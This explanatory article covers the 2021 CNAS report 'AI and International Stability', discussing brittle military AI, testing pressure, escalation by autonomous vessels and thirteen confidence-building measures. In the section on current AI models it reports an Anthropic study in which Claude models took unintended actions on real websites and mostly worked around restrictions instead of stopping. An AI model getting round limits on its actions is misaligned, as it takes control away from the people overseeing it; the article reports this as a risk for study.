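# AI and International Stability: the 2021 CNAS report on military AI, accidental escalation and confidence-building measures

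## The 2021 report and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from recruitment and promotion to surveillance, early warning and combat. In January 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense policy, published *AI and International Stability*, a report on how this could affect relations between rival states. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, wrote it. The report focuses mainly on war that no government chose, and it examines thirteen steps that states could take to make such a war less likely.

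The report grew out of a CNAS project on AI and international stability, which held workshops in Washington, at Oxford, at Stanford and online in 2019 and 2020. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the work. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views are those of Scharre and Horowitz. Scharre had already written about autonomous weapons in his book *Army of None* (2018) and his 2020 doctoral thesis. Horowitz had written about the diplomatic side. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Orbis*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that the Cold War's methods for calming rivalry could serve as a model for military AI, but would probably fail unless governments adapted them to present conditions.

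Both men have also made policy. Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to Just Security's author page *Paul Scharre*, and led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He is now executive vice president of CNAS. Horowitz had worked in the Pentagon's policy office before and returned after the report came out. He became the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2022 and the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities in July 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*. (His university biography, Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz*, combines the two posts and dates the second from 2022 to 2024.) He played a major role in rewriting Directive 3000.09 and returned to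 his university in 2024. Scharre and Horowitz therefore wrote the report as people close to American defense policy, and in it they often weigh a proposal partly by whether Washington would accept it.

### Five terms

An AI system is *brittle* if it works well in the conditions its designers expected but fails sharply when those conditions change. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of self-driving cars, which may be safer than human drivers in some settings but deadly in situations a person would handle easily. Good laboratory results tend to come before the failures, so a military can easily overestimate such a system when buying it.

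*Test and evaluation* (T&E) means the trials by which a military checks that a system works and is safe before fielding it. The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires trials to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Trials must also show that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it will break off or ask its operator for further input.

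An *autonomous system* is a machine, such as an uncrewed ship or aircraft, that chooses some of its actions without a human directing each one. One example is a patrol drone that continues its mission after losing its radio link. The Pentagon's term, autonomous weapon system, is narrower. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the official definition as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Pentagon's directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it excludes an unarmed surveillance drone that picks its own route. Such a drone is still relevant to the report because it could cause a border incident.

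Neither term has a sharp boundary. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. The US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun, date from the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human can.

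*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a crisis or war grows worse through actions that no political leader intended to have that effect. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might stray over a disputed border, and the government on the other side might take the flight for a deliberate probe. The aircraft could stray because of a malfunction, or because its software worked exactly as written in a situation its programmers never considered.

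A *confidence-building measure* (CBM) is a step that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended conflict, usually through transparency, notification or monitoring. For example, a navy might tell its rival how its uncrewed boats will behave before sending them into contested waters.

### The argument

Horowitz and Scharre start from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the computer or the internal combustion engine, rather than a discrete weapon that governments can name in a treaty, like a missile or a submarine. Each of its many military uses could stabilize or destabilize relations between states. Armed forces will adopt AI just as they adopted electricity, so policy can only affect how they do so. At a CNAS panel two months later, Horowitz said that he had at times doubted the prospects for formal arms control over AI, but thought that governments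 could still "buy down risk" through transparency, common standards and rules of behavior (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021).

The report also calls fears of an "AI arms race" overblown. Military spending on AI was then relatively modest, and the report treated the adoption of AI as one more stage in the decades-long spread of computers and networks through the armed forces. That account is now out of date. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub 2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on new technologies, a category wider than AI, at tens of billions of dollars. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) describes AI-enabled command systems and cheap semi-autonomous drones as reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East. Scharre, who co-wrote the 2021 report, has also updated its account.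 *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) notes that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

The rest of the argument does not depend on small budgets, because the danger comes from each side's fear of falling behind, and a larger and faster build-up increases that fear. The phrase "arms race" also needs care, because publicly declaring a race can help to cause one. According to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a scholarly article on the ethics of preparing for war, governments that make this declaration about AI imply that every state must field AI weapons as soon as possible to be secure.

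Horowitz and Scharre trace the risks to changes in the character of war, the limits of the technology, and the nature of particular missions. The first could cause trouble even if every system worked, and their main example is speed. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and American ones of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for humans to follow. A government might then reluctantly hand decisions to machines because its opponent had done so or seemed about to. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster but badly. At that speed, a common wartime accident, such as an attack on one's own troops or on civilians, could grow into a catastrophe before anyone had time to intervene. Leaders would also find it harder to end the fighting.

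Other changes could make war more or less likely, and the report does not predict which. As military strength comes to depend more on software, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger and may enter wars they wrongly expect to win. But AI might also improve intelligence enough for them to judge one another's strength more accurately and avoid some wars. Leaders might take more risks because fewer of their own people would die, or fewer risks because they regard AI weapons as uniquely dangerous.

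Machines also lack fear and loss aversion. In dogfighting trials, AI agents could accept more danger to themselves, so they used tactics that human pilots avoid. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge in a footnote that the software had the advantage of full knowledge of its surroundings. This is the most speculative part of the report. Much of the evidence comes from computer games, contests like the dogfighting trials and forecasts by military writers, and Horowitz and Scharre doubt that the particular algorithms would transfer well to combat.

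The technology's limits are a stronger reason for concern. AI systems are brittle, and rivals may cut testing short for fear of being second, creating a race to the bottom on safety. A machine on a disputed border also cannot weigh the political situation as a soldier can. Some missions, especially those involving nuclear weapons, are inherently dangerous, and even a system that works as intended could do harm.

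The case for reducing the risk of accidental escalation rests on a shared interest. Two governments may be bitter rivals and prepare for war against each other, but neither wants a war that begins by mistake. This interest is narrow, but it allows them to cooperate without liking each other or giving up an advantage they value.

### Confidence-building measures and their record

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that war might come, but they shared an interest in making sure it would start only by deliberate decision. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum to create a hotline between their leaders. Other agreements followed, including the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In 1975 the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, held in Helsinki, made the confidence-building measure (CBM) a formal concept.

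Horowitz and Scharre adapt their list of types from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, who distinguished four:

- sharing information and keeping channels of communication open, as the hotline did
- allowing inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for military operations
- limits on the readiness of forces and on what they may do

None of the thirteen measures in the report relies on inspectors. A machine's programming is not visible from outside, which *AI and International Stability* describes as a major hurdle to verifying any arms control agreement on autonomous systems.

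The report defines arms control as an agreement to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or uses of them. The authors leave the topic to other work, but note that the more useful a weapon seems for winning wars, the harder it is to regulate. They add that the great powers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries often foresaw the danger of a new weapon, such as poison gas or aerial bombing, but still wrote rules that did not fit the form it finally took. CBMs require less of governments, so governments can agree to them sooner. The two categories overlap somewhat, since one of the thirteen measures, a ban on a class of nuclear-armed vehicles, would count as arms control under the report's own definition.

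The record of CBMs since the Cold War is mixed. India and China have several covering their disputed Himalayan border, but these did not prevent the clashes of 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the measures probably kept the death toll down, because troops on both sides generally refrained from using firearms, in line with agreements of 1996 and 2005. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how the clashes would have gone without the agreements. The regional forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has kept governments talking about the South China Sea, but it works by consensus and has had difficulty turning talk into policy on the contested questions.

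Cyberspace is the more worrying precedent. States could not agree on basic definitions, some wanted to escape any limits, and the United States, China and Russia had no clear common interest in how states should behave there. Military AI has at least the first problem. A group of negotiators in Geneva took up the definition of lethal autonomous weapons a decade ago, and Horowitz and Kahn report that it has only recently agreed on how to characterize them and has yet to define them. States may have more of a common interest in military AI, because many benefit from what they do in cyberspace, whereas it is hard to see who would benefit from an accidental war. But a state that wants to avoid accidents may still dislike a particular measure that would prevent them.

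### The thirteen measures

The table groups the measures by the danger each is meant to reduce. Diplomats use "Track II" to mean talks between experts who hold no government office.

| Danger | Measures |
|---|---|
| Mistrust between rivals over military AI in general | 1. Promoting norms for responsible use<br>2. Track II academic dialogues<br>3. Military-to-military dialogues<br>4. A code of conduct |
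| Accidents with unreliable systems that militaries field too soon | 5. Public statements by leaders on the importance of T&E<br>6. Openness about T&E processes<br>7. International T&E standards for military AI<br>8. Shared civilian research on AI safety |
| Unintended clashes involving autonomous systems in disputed areas | 9. An international autonomous incidents agreement<br>10. Marking systems to show their degree of autonomy<br>11. Areas off-limits to autonomous systems |
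| Accidental nuclear war | 12. Strict human control over nuclear launch decisions<br>13. A ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms |

Horowitz and Scharre offer these measures as "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination", and say they do not specifically advocate any of them. They describe drawbacks as well as benefits. In practice they supported the measures somewhat more than that wording suggests. Both advised the National Security Commission on AI, which the US Congress had set up, and its final report of March 2021 took up several of the same ideas. On the CNAS panel that week, according to the CNAS transcript, Horowitz welcomed this and called the measures "recommendations".

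## Unreliable systems fielded too soon

Machine-learning software learns from examples, but armed forces often have few examples of the events they most need it to recognize. No country has a record of past nuclear attacks to train a warning system on. Horowitz and Scharre point out that data on how an enemy behaves across a whole battlefield are also scarce. Developers therefore rely on simulations, exercises and data from earlier operations.

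Suppose a navy trains software to recognize hostile boats from pictures taken in good weather during its own exercises. The software does well in trials under the same conditions, and the navy buys it. In a war, the enemy repaints its boats, lays smoke and attacks in the rain. The software still labels every picture, though none of its training pictures looked like these, and its operators may discover the problem only when it marks a fishing vessel as a target.

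Conventional software is easier to check in advance than a learned system. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, gives the example of automatic braking. In a conventional system, engineers decide beforehand how the car will respond to each radar reading, and reviewers can inspect those decisions in the code. A learned system makes many of its decisions after testing, while in use.

### How brittle the systems are

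Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, questioned whether AI systems are reliable even within their design limits, and whether they fail sharply outside them. The best image classifiers of 2020 got more than one image in ten wrong on their first guess, even when the images were similar to their training data. Aviation software standards allow about one failure per thousand hours for low-risk functions and one per billion hours for the most critical. A classifier that processes ten images a second could get no more than about three in a hundred million wrong and still meet the loosest standard.

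Lohn tested what happens outside the limits by degrading a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, in ten ways, including blur, darkness and patches that hid part of the picture. He applied each distortion at ten strengths, then had five well-known networks classify the results. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the distortion grew, though some declines were steep, and many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch hiding the same area. Published results for a speech-recognition system were similar. It made fewer errors than people on clearly read newspaper text (3.1% of words against 5.0%) but more on recordings with real background noise (21.6% against 11.8%).

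The study's networks and accuracy figures are long out of date, but its method of measuring how often a system fails in the conditions it will actually meet is still useful. Even a gradual decline in accuracy can be dangerous, because a drop from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, and a single error can sink the wrong boat. Lohn also set deliberate attacks aside, remarking that snow does not change the way it falls to defeat an algorithm, so his results do not cover an enemy who adapts.

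Armed forces rarely publish failure rates for AI-guided weapons, so the more recent evidence is mostly incidents. A Reuters investigation in August 2025 reported that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before, and a second one had run into it. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it. Reuters attributed both incidents to a mix of software failures and human error. Both happened in trials, where a military should want to find such faults, but they show how basic the faults could still be.

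Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a drone team in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that about 43% of his team's attack flights hit their target. The share fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical faults or jamming. People flew these drones, so the figures do not measure AI, but they show how far field conditions can differ from a demonstration. Jamming of radio links is also one reason armies want drones that can finish an attack on their own.

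### Why a military might hurry

A military can adopt a new technology too late and lose an advantage, or too early and field something that does not work. Horowitz and Scharre think that armed forces arguably put avoiding accidents second to keeping up with rivals. Accidents are a routine part of military life, even in training. Competition appears to have had a similar effect in business, and Horowitz and Scharre cite the development of self-driving cars and Boeing's rush to match Airbus with the 737 Max as examples.

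The pressure to field unready systems is strongest just before and during a war. Competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany diverted money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. These precedents show governments turning to unready technology under pressure. They are weaker evidence for the report's further claim that doing so causes accidents that widen a conflict, because the losses from Germany's decision fell mainly on Germany itself.

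An example shows when rivals can escape the pressure to field systems too soon. Two states, A and B, are each developing an autonomous weapon, and each must choose whether to test it fully or rush it into service. The numbers are invented. Higher numbers are better for A, and B's results follow the same pattern.

| What A and B do | A's result if hurrying is only a precaution | A's result if hurrying always pays |
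|---|---:|---:|
| Both test fully | 4 | 4 |
| A hurries, B tests | 3 | 5 |
| Both hurry | 2 | 2 |
| A tests, B hurries | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, A does best by testing if B tests (4 against 3) and by hurrying if B hurries (2 against 0). Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. Testing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and hurrying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so testing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If A thinks the chances are even, it will hurry, although it would prefer that both sides test. If an assurance from B persuades A that the probability is three in four, A will test, because its only reason to hurry is the risk that B will.

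The only change in the right-hand column is that A now gains 5 by hurrying while B tests, perhaps because a short lead would let it seize disputed territory. Hurrying is then better for A whatever B does, so no assurance can persuade it to test. Both sides hurry and get 2, when each could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, the states would need a way to detect and punish cheating, or a reason to think a hurried weapon is worth less than they had supposed.

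That second way out depends on what governments believe about the technology. If the true value of hurrying first is 3 but enthusiasts in the defense ministry put it at 5, the state will behave as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Accurate test results could correct the mistake, but a hurried program does not produce them.

There is a strong argument that this danger is overstated, because armed forces want weapons that work, and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes this point about nuclear systems, and adds that the difficulty of validating AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Horowitz expects the risk to be greatest if progress is moderate, when there is enough enthusiasm to prompt deployment but researchers have not yet solved large problems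 of safety and reliability. If progress is slower, militaries will judge the systems unready and not deploy them, and if it is faster, the systems may become reliable before many accidents occur.

Recent American conduct fits this warning better than the reassurance. The Biden administration's policy called for rigorous testing protocols for AI models, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He described the cut as a way to remove duplication. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth treated testing and certification rules as possible obstacles to rapid fielding and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was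 a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

Neither step proves that an unsafe weapon has reached American forces, since the armed services still run their own trials. But the desire for weapons that work did not protect the office that checks whether they do. An article in Just Security on the 2026 summit in Spain argues that military procurement takes time partly because engineers need it to verify a system, so compressing the process too far removes the chance to ask questions and intervene.

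### Four measures on testing

Four of the report's thirteen measures are meant to reduce the pressure to cut testing short.

The simplest measure is for leaders to stress publicly, alone or in a joint statement, that they will test military AI thoroughly. In the example above, this raises *p*. It also helps officials at home who want more time for trials, because they can quote their own minister. Horowitz and Scharre add that such statements are more persuasive when a government also invests heavily in testing. By the same reasoning, the American cuts would make a new statement from Washington less persuasive. The direct cost is small. Developers find faults through experiments and trials, so an emphasis on testing need not discourage experiment, as critics may object. The objection is stronger in wartime, because a delay of some months can lead to deaths.

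Governments could also publish their testing process, such as the stages a system goes through and who must approve it, while keeping the results and the system's capabilities secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, since it urges other states to conduct strict reviews but does not release its own. Washington might therefore accept this measure more readily than an intrusive one. However, a rival would learn only that the rules exist, and would still have to guess whether anyone followed them in a particular case.

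A third possibility is a common international standard for adequate testing, perhaps building on civilian ones. No one could enforce or verify it, but it would give states that want to be careful something definite to agree on. The car industry grades each possible failure by how severe it would be, how likely the situation is and how easily a driver could regain control. Lohn suggests that a standard for AI might add a scale running from conditions like those in training to conditions very far from them, with an acceptable failure rate at each level.

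Finally, civilian scientists from rival states could work together on AI safety, as American and Soviet scientists did on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975. The work need not involve any military system, so governments might find it easier to approve. But AI knowledge is general-purpose. A method that makes a delivery robot more dependable may do the same for a missile, so governments would have to choose the topics carefully.

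That problem affects all four measures. If they succeed, the adversary's weapons will cause fewer accidents but also work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre leave each government to decide whether it fears the accidents or the better weapons more. In the example above, the 4 for mutual testing depends on A being content to face a well-tested rival. If A would rather face faulty weapons, the number is lower, and if it falls below 3, even a perfectly credible promise from B will not lead A to test.

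One way to limit this drawback is to share only what makes a weapon safer without making it stronger. Horowitz compares this to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but concedes that it is technically unclear how an equivalent for AI would work. Tests of whether a drone stays inside its assigned area or shuts down on command look more suitable for sharing than tests of target recognition under jamming, because a rival would learn much less from them about how to hit a target.

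### Norms and a code of conduct

The other two measures are broader. One is promoting norms, which a state can do by announcing principles for its own use of military AI, as the Pentagon did in 2020. Two of the Pentagon's five principles concern reliability. The department said it would give each AI system explicit, well-defined uses, test the system for those uses throughout its life, and keep the ability to switch it off if it behaved in unintended ways. Such announcements may encourage other states to do the same and give cautious officials something to cite. But if a government's conduct plainly contradicts its principles, it loses credibility and may discredit the norm.

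A code of conduct goes further, because several states agree on the same written rules, binding or not, but it can also go wrong in more ways. A vague code may use up diplomatic effort that a stricter one needs. Disagreement over details may lead states to set up rival forums, as arguably happened with cyberspace. A state that holds back because it trusts the code is exposed if another cheats, and Horowitz and Scharre think democracies face more of this risk because their bureaucracies tend to enforce the agreements they sign. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect governments to prefer an informal code that doesn't restrict any state's capabilities, which also limits how much the code can achieve.

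The United States launched the nonbinding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Endorsing states accept that their military use of AI must comply with international law and remain within a responsible human chain of command. The provisions on testing and deactivating systems closely follow the Pentagon's principles. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. They included Britain, Japan, Australia and Libya, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Horowitz now puts the number at sixty. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

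The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, which could have turned general principles into shared testing practice. According to Just Security, that process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The text still exists, but the United States, which sponsored it, is no longer working to apply it.

The Netherlands and South Korea have led a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding document, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, records how support changed.

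| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | No | No |

The Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) gives the figure of 35 out of 85 states attending. The later list, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not Russia, India or Israel.

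The 2026 document is the most specific of the three on testing. The endorsing states undertake to promote robust testing and to write testing requirements into their policies, doctrine and procurement (REAIM, 2026). They also agree to consider assessing risks before deployment, including the risk of unanticipated behavior, and to update those assessments as conditions change. This greater detail may have reduced support. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal obligation. Other delegates blamed the lower support on uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

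At the summit, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but unwilling to restrict themselves while adversaries did not. If he meant the term strictly, declarations like this one cannot help much. But he explained that Russia and China were moving very fast, and a state that hurries for that reason may be acting from fear. If so, credible assurances could still change its choice, but they would have to come from the states it fears, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed the declaration.

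Those powers take part in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Before the parties' conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules for machines that could kill without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On November 21 the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years.

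The choice of verb was deliberate. The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the drafts changed during the final night. A proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and by 3:30 a.m. a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed, reportedly because Russia would not accept it. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies also reported that Russia and the United States had resisted binding rules.

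The coming talks are meant to settle which autonomous weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which states may keep under regulation. That is closer to arms control than to the report's testing measures, though any rule requiring weapons to behave predictably would need trials to show that they do. The final text will again need the consent of every party, including Russia and the United States.

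## Autonomous forces meeting in disputed areas

A well-tested machine can still cause an incident if it meets a rival's forces in a situation its programmers did not foresee. Rival forces often meet without being at war, for example in the South China Sea, in the Black Sea and on the border between India and China. Horowitz and Scharre note that by 2021 drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. Greater autonomy could complicate such meetings in several ways, as the following hypothetical case illustrates.

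### A vessel out of contact

Suppose two countries claim the same shoal, and one of them sends an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel to watch it for three days. The vessel is programmed to follow at a distance of 200 meters any foreign ship that comes within five miles. On the second day the radio link fails. A few hours later a rival coast guard cutter crosses the shoal, taking an injured fisherman to port by the shortest route.

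A human captain with orders to defend the country's claims without starting a war would probably stay farther back. The software follows the cutter at 200 meters, as instructed. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the commander would not have wanted this. Commanders cannot foresee every situation, so when they send out an autonomous system, they commit in advance to whatever it is programmed to do.

The rival then sends an uncrewed escort boat, programmed to stay between the cutter and any pursuer. The vessel goes 10% faster than the escort to get around it, and the escort goes 10% faster than the vessel to stay in front. Each round raises the speed by 21%, so after six rounds, boats that started at 10 knots are doing more than 30, close to a crewed ship. Either program would be harmless alone. In a similar loop on Amazon in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs each set their price at a fixed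 multiple of the other's and pushed a textbook on fly biology above $23 million.

The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, shows the same effect on a larger scale. US market regulators traced it to an automated program selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' software bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

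No one can pause two navies in this way. If both boats are armed, and each fleet's software treats an attack on one vessel as an attack on all, the fighting could spread before either government hears of the first collision. This is the "hyperwar" some American writers fear. It would require governments to let software decide far more than a patrol route, and Horowitz and Scharre expect that humans would still decide how to respond to most incidents.

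In the shoal scenario, the vessel's owner learns of the chase by telephone and wants to end it, but cannot recall the vessel. The owner could have programmed it to go home whenever it lost contact, but then the rival could clear the shoal by jamming communications. The inability to recall forces could also break a ceasefire. This problem is older than autonomous weapons. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

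Meanwhile, the rival government has to decide whether the chase was an accident or a test of its resolve. The owner calls it an accident, but a government that had ordered the chase might well say so too. Suppose the rival thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and expects a government to always claim an accident if the chase was accidental and to do so four times out of five if it was ordered. The claim then lowers the rival's estimate of the probability that the chase was ordered only from 50% to 44%.

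### Broad orders and current AI models

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That is no longer true, because a current language model can understand an order to defend a claim without starting a war, recognize that a cutter with a patient on board is no threat, and explain why the autonomous vessel should keep back.

It is less certain whether it would act on that understanding every time. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The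 cases show that a model capable of understanding an instruction may still get around a limit on its actions, and a commander with no radio link depends on such limits. They can't be used to estimate how often this would happen on a ship.

Even a low failure rate matters across a fleet. If software misjudges one encounter in a thousand, and a navy's vessels have 2,000 encounters a year, the navy should expect an average of two misjudgments a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 86%. They may not be independent, because every vessel runs the same software, and a situation that causes an error on one vessel will probably cause errors on the rest. A small boat out of contact must also rely on its onboard computers, so its software may be much less capable than the best models.

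### Evidence from drones and wargames

Some evidence suggests that uncrewed systems make crises less dangerous. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that about 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested whether this restraint is general in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals a crisis in which the adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and Lin-Greenberg used a survey experiment to check the result. But governments may also send drones on missions they consider too risky for a crew, and may be quicker to shoot down an adversary's drones. This could lead to more incidents,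 though each would be less dangerous.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, described a wargame in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A single game can show that war could start this way, but not how often it would.

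The two findings are compatible. Lin-Greenberg's players had lost a machine and had time to consider their response, whereas in the RAND game the machines acted quickly. In the invented case, the rival sinking the vessel would probably be less dangerous than the vessel ramming the cutter. No one can yet quantify either risk. In Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, a paper on how the United States and China could prevent or contain military crises involving AI, Melanie Sisson observed that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any broad category of such crises. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a reply from Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes this point and argues that confidence-building will first require the two countries to overcome their fear of each other's preparations.

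### An autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre's main proposal for such encounters is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972, after their warships had harassed each other through the 1960s and some had collided. It restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, set signals for ships to show what they were doing, and required the two navies to meet regularly to review incidents.

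Many officials and scholars credit the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with making accidental clashes less likely, but it did not prevent deliberate ones. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in the Black Sea. The captains understood each other well enough, but their governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to pass through those waters.

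Agreements between the United States and China have had the same weakness. The two governments signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on air and sea encounters in 2014. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Clearer rules will not stop a government that makes close approaches on purpose to discourage the other side's flights, but they may help when a machine approaches by mistake. Horowitz and Scharre saw the existing agreements as something to build on, and noted that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, had publicly advocated confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020.

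*AI and International Stability* also cites maritime prize law as a precedent, which European states developed mainly between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Like an autonomous vessel without a radio link, warships and privateers (private ships licensed by a government to attack enemy trade) spent long periods beyond the reach of orders. Prize law therefore set in advance which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves, when they could use force and seize cargo, and what they owed to a captured crew.

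Such an agreement also avoids one difficulty of arms control, because other states can see how a vessel behaves even though they cannot inspect its code. This only works if the rules concern things an observer can measure. A radar operator can check whether an uncrewed vessel stays a mile from crewed ships, but not whether its software adequately accounts for the risk of war.

Under such an agreement, the vessel's owner would have told the rival beforehand that an uncrewed vessel would be at the shoal for three days and would stay a mile from any ship with a crew. The cutter could then have crossed undisturbed. If a fault had brought the vessel closer, the rival could have compared its behavior with the declared pattern and would have had better reason to believe the owner's claim that it was an accident. The agreement could also include a hotline, which would not restore the radio link but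 would let the owner explain what the vessel would probably do next and when it was due to leave.

Horowitz and Scharre add that a state could unilaterally declare that its autonomous systems will never fire first but will fire back. If every state adopted this "shoot-second" rule, no autonomous system would start an exchange of fire. At the shoal, the cutter's crew would know that they were safe from the vessel as long as they did not shoot at it.

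### When the rule holds and when it collapses

The best rules enforce themselves, because breaking them hurts the state that does so. An army that kills prisoners, for example, teaches its enemies to fight to the death. Whether shoot-second is such a rule depends on what a state gains by shooting first. Let *g* be the value of destroying the rival's vessel, *L* the loss if it fires back, *q* the probability that the first shot disables it, and *c* the diplomatic cost of having visibly broken the rule. Shooting first pays only if

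*g* > (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*.

With invented values of *g* = 3, *L* = 5 and *c* = 1, it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 60%. More accurate weapons therefore weaken the rule, while cameras and radar records that make a violation obvious strengthen it by raising *c*.

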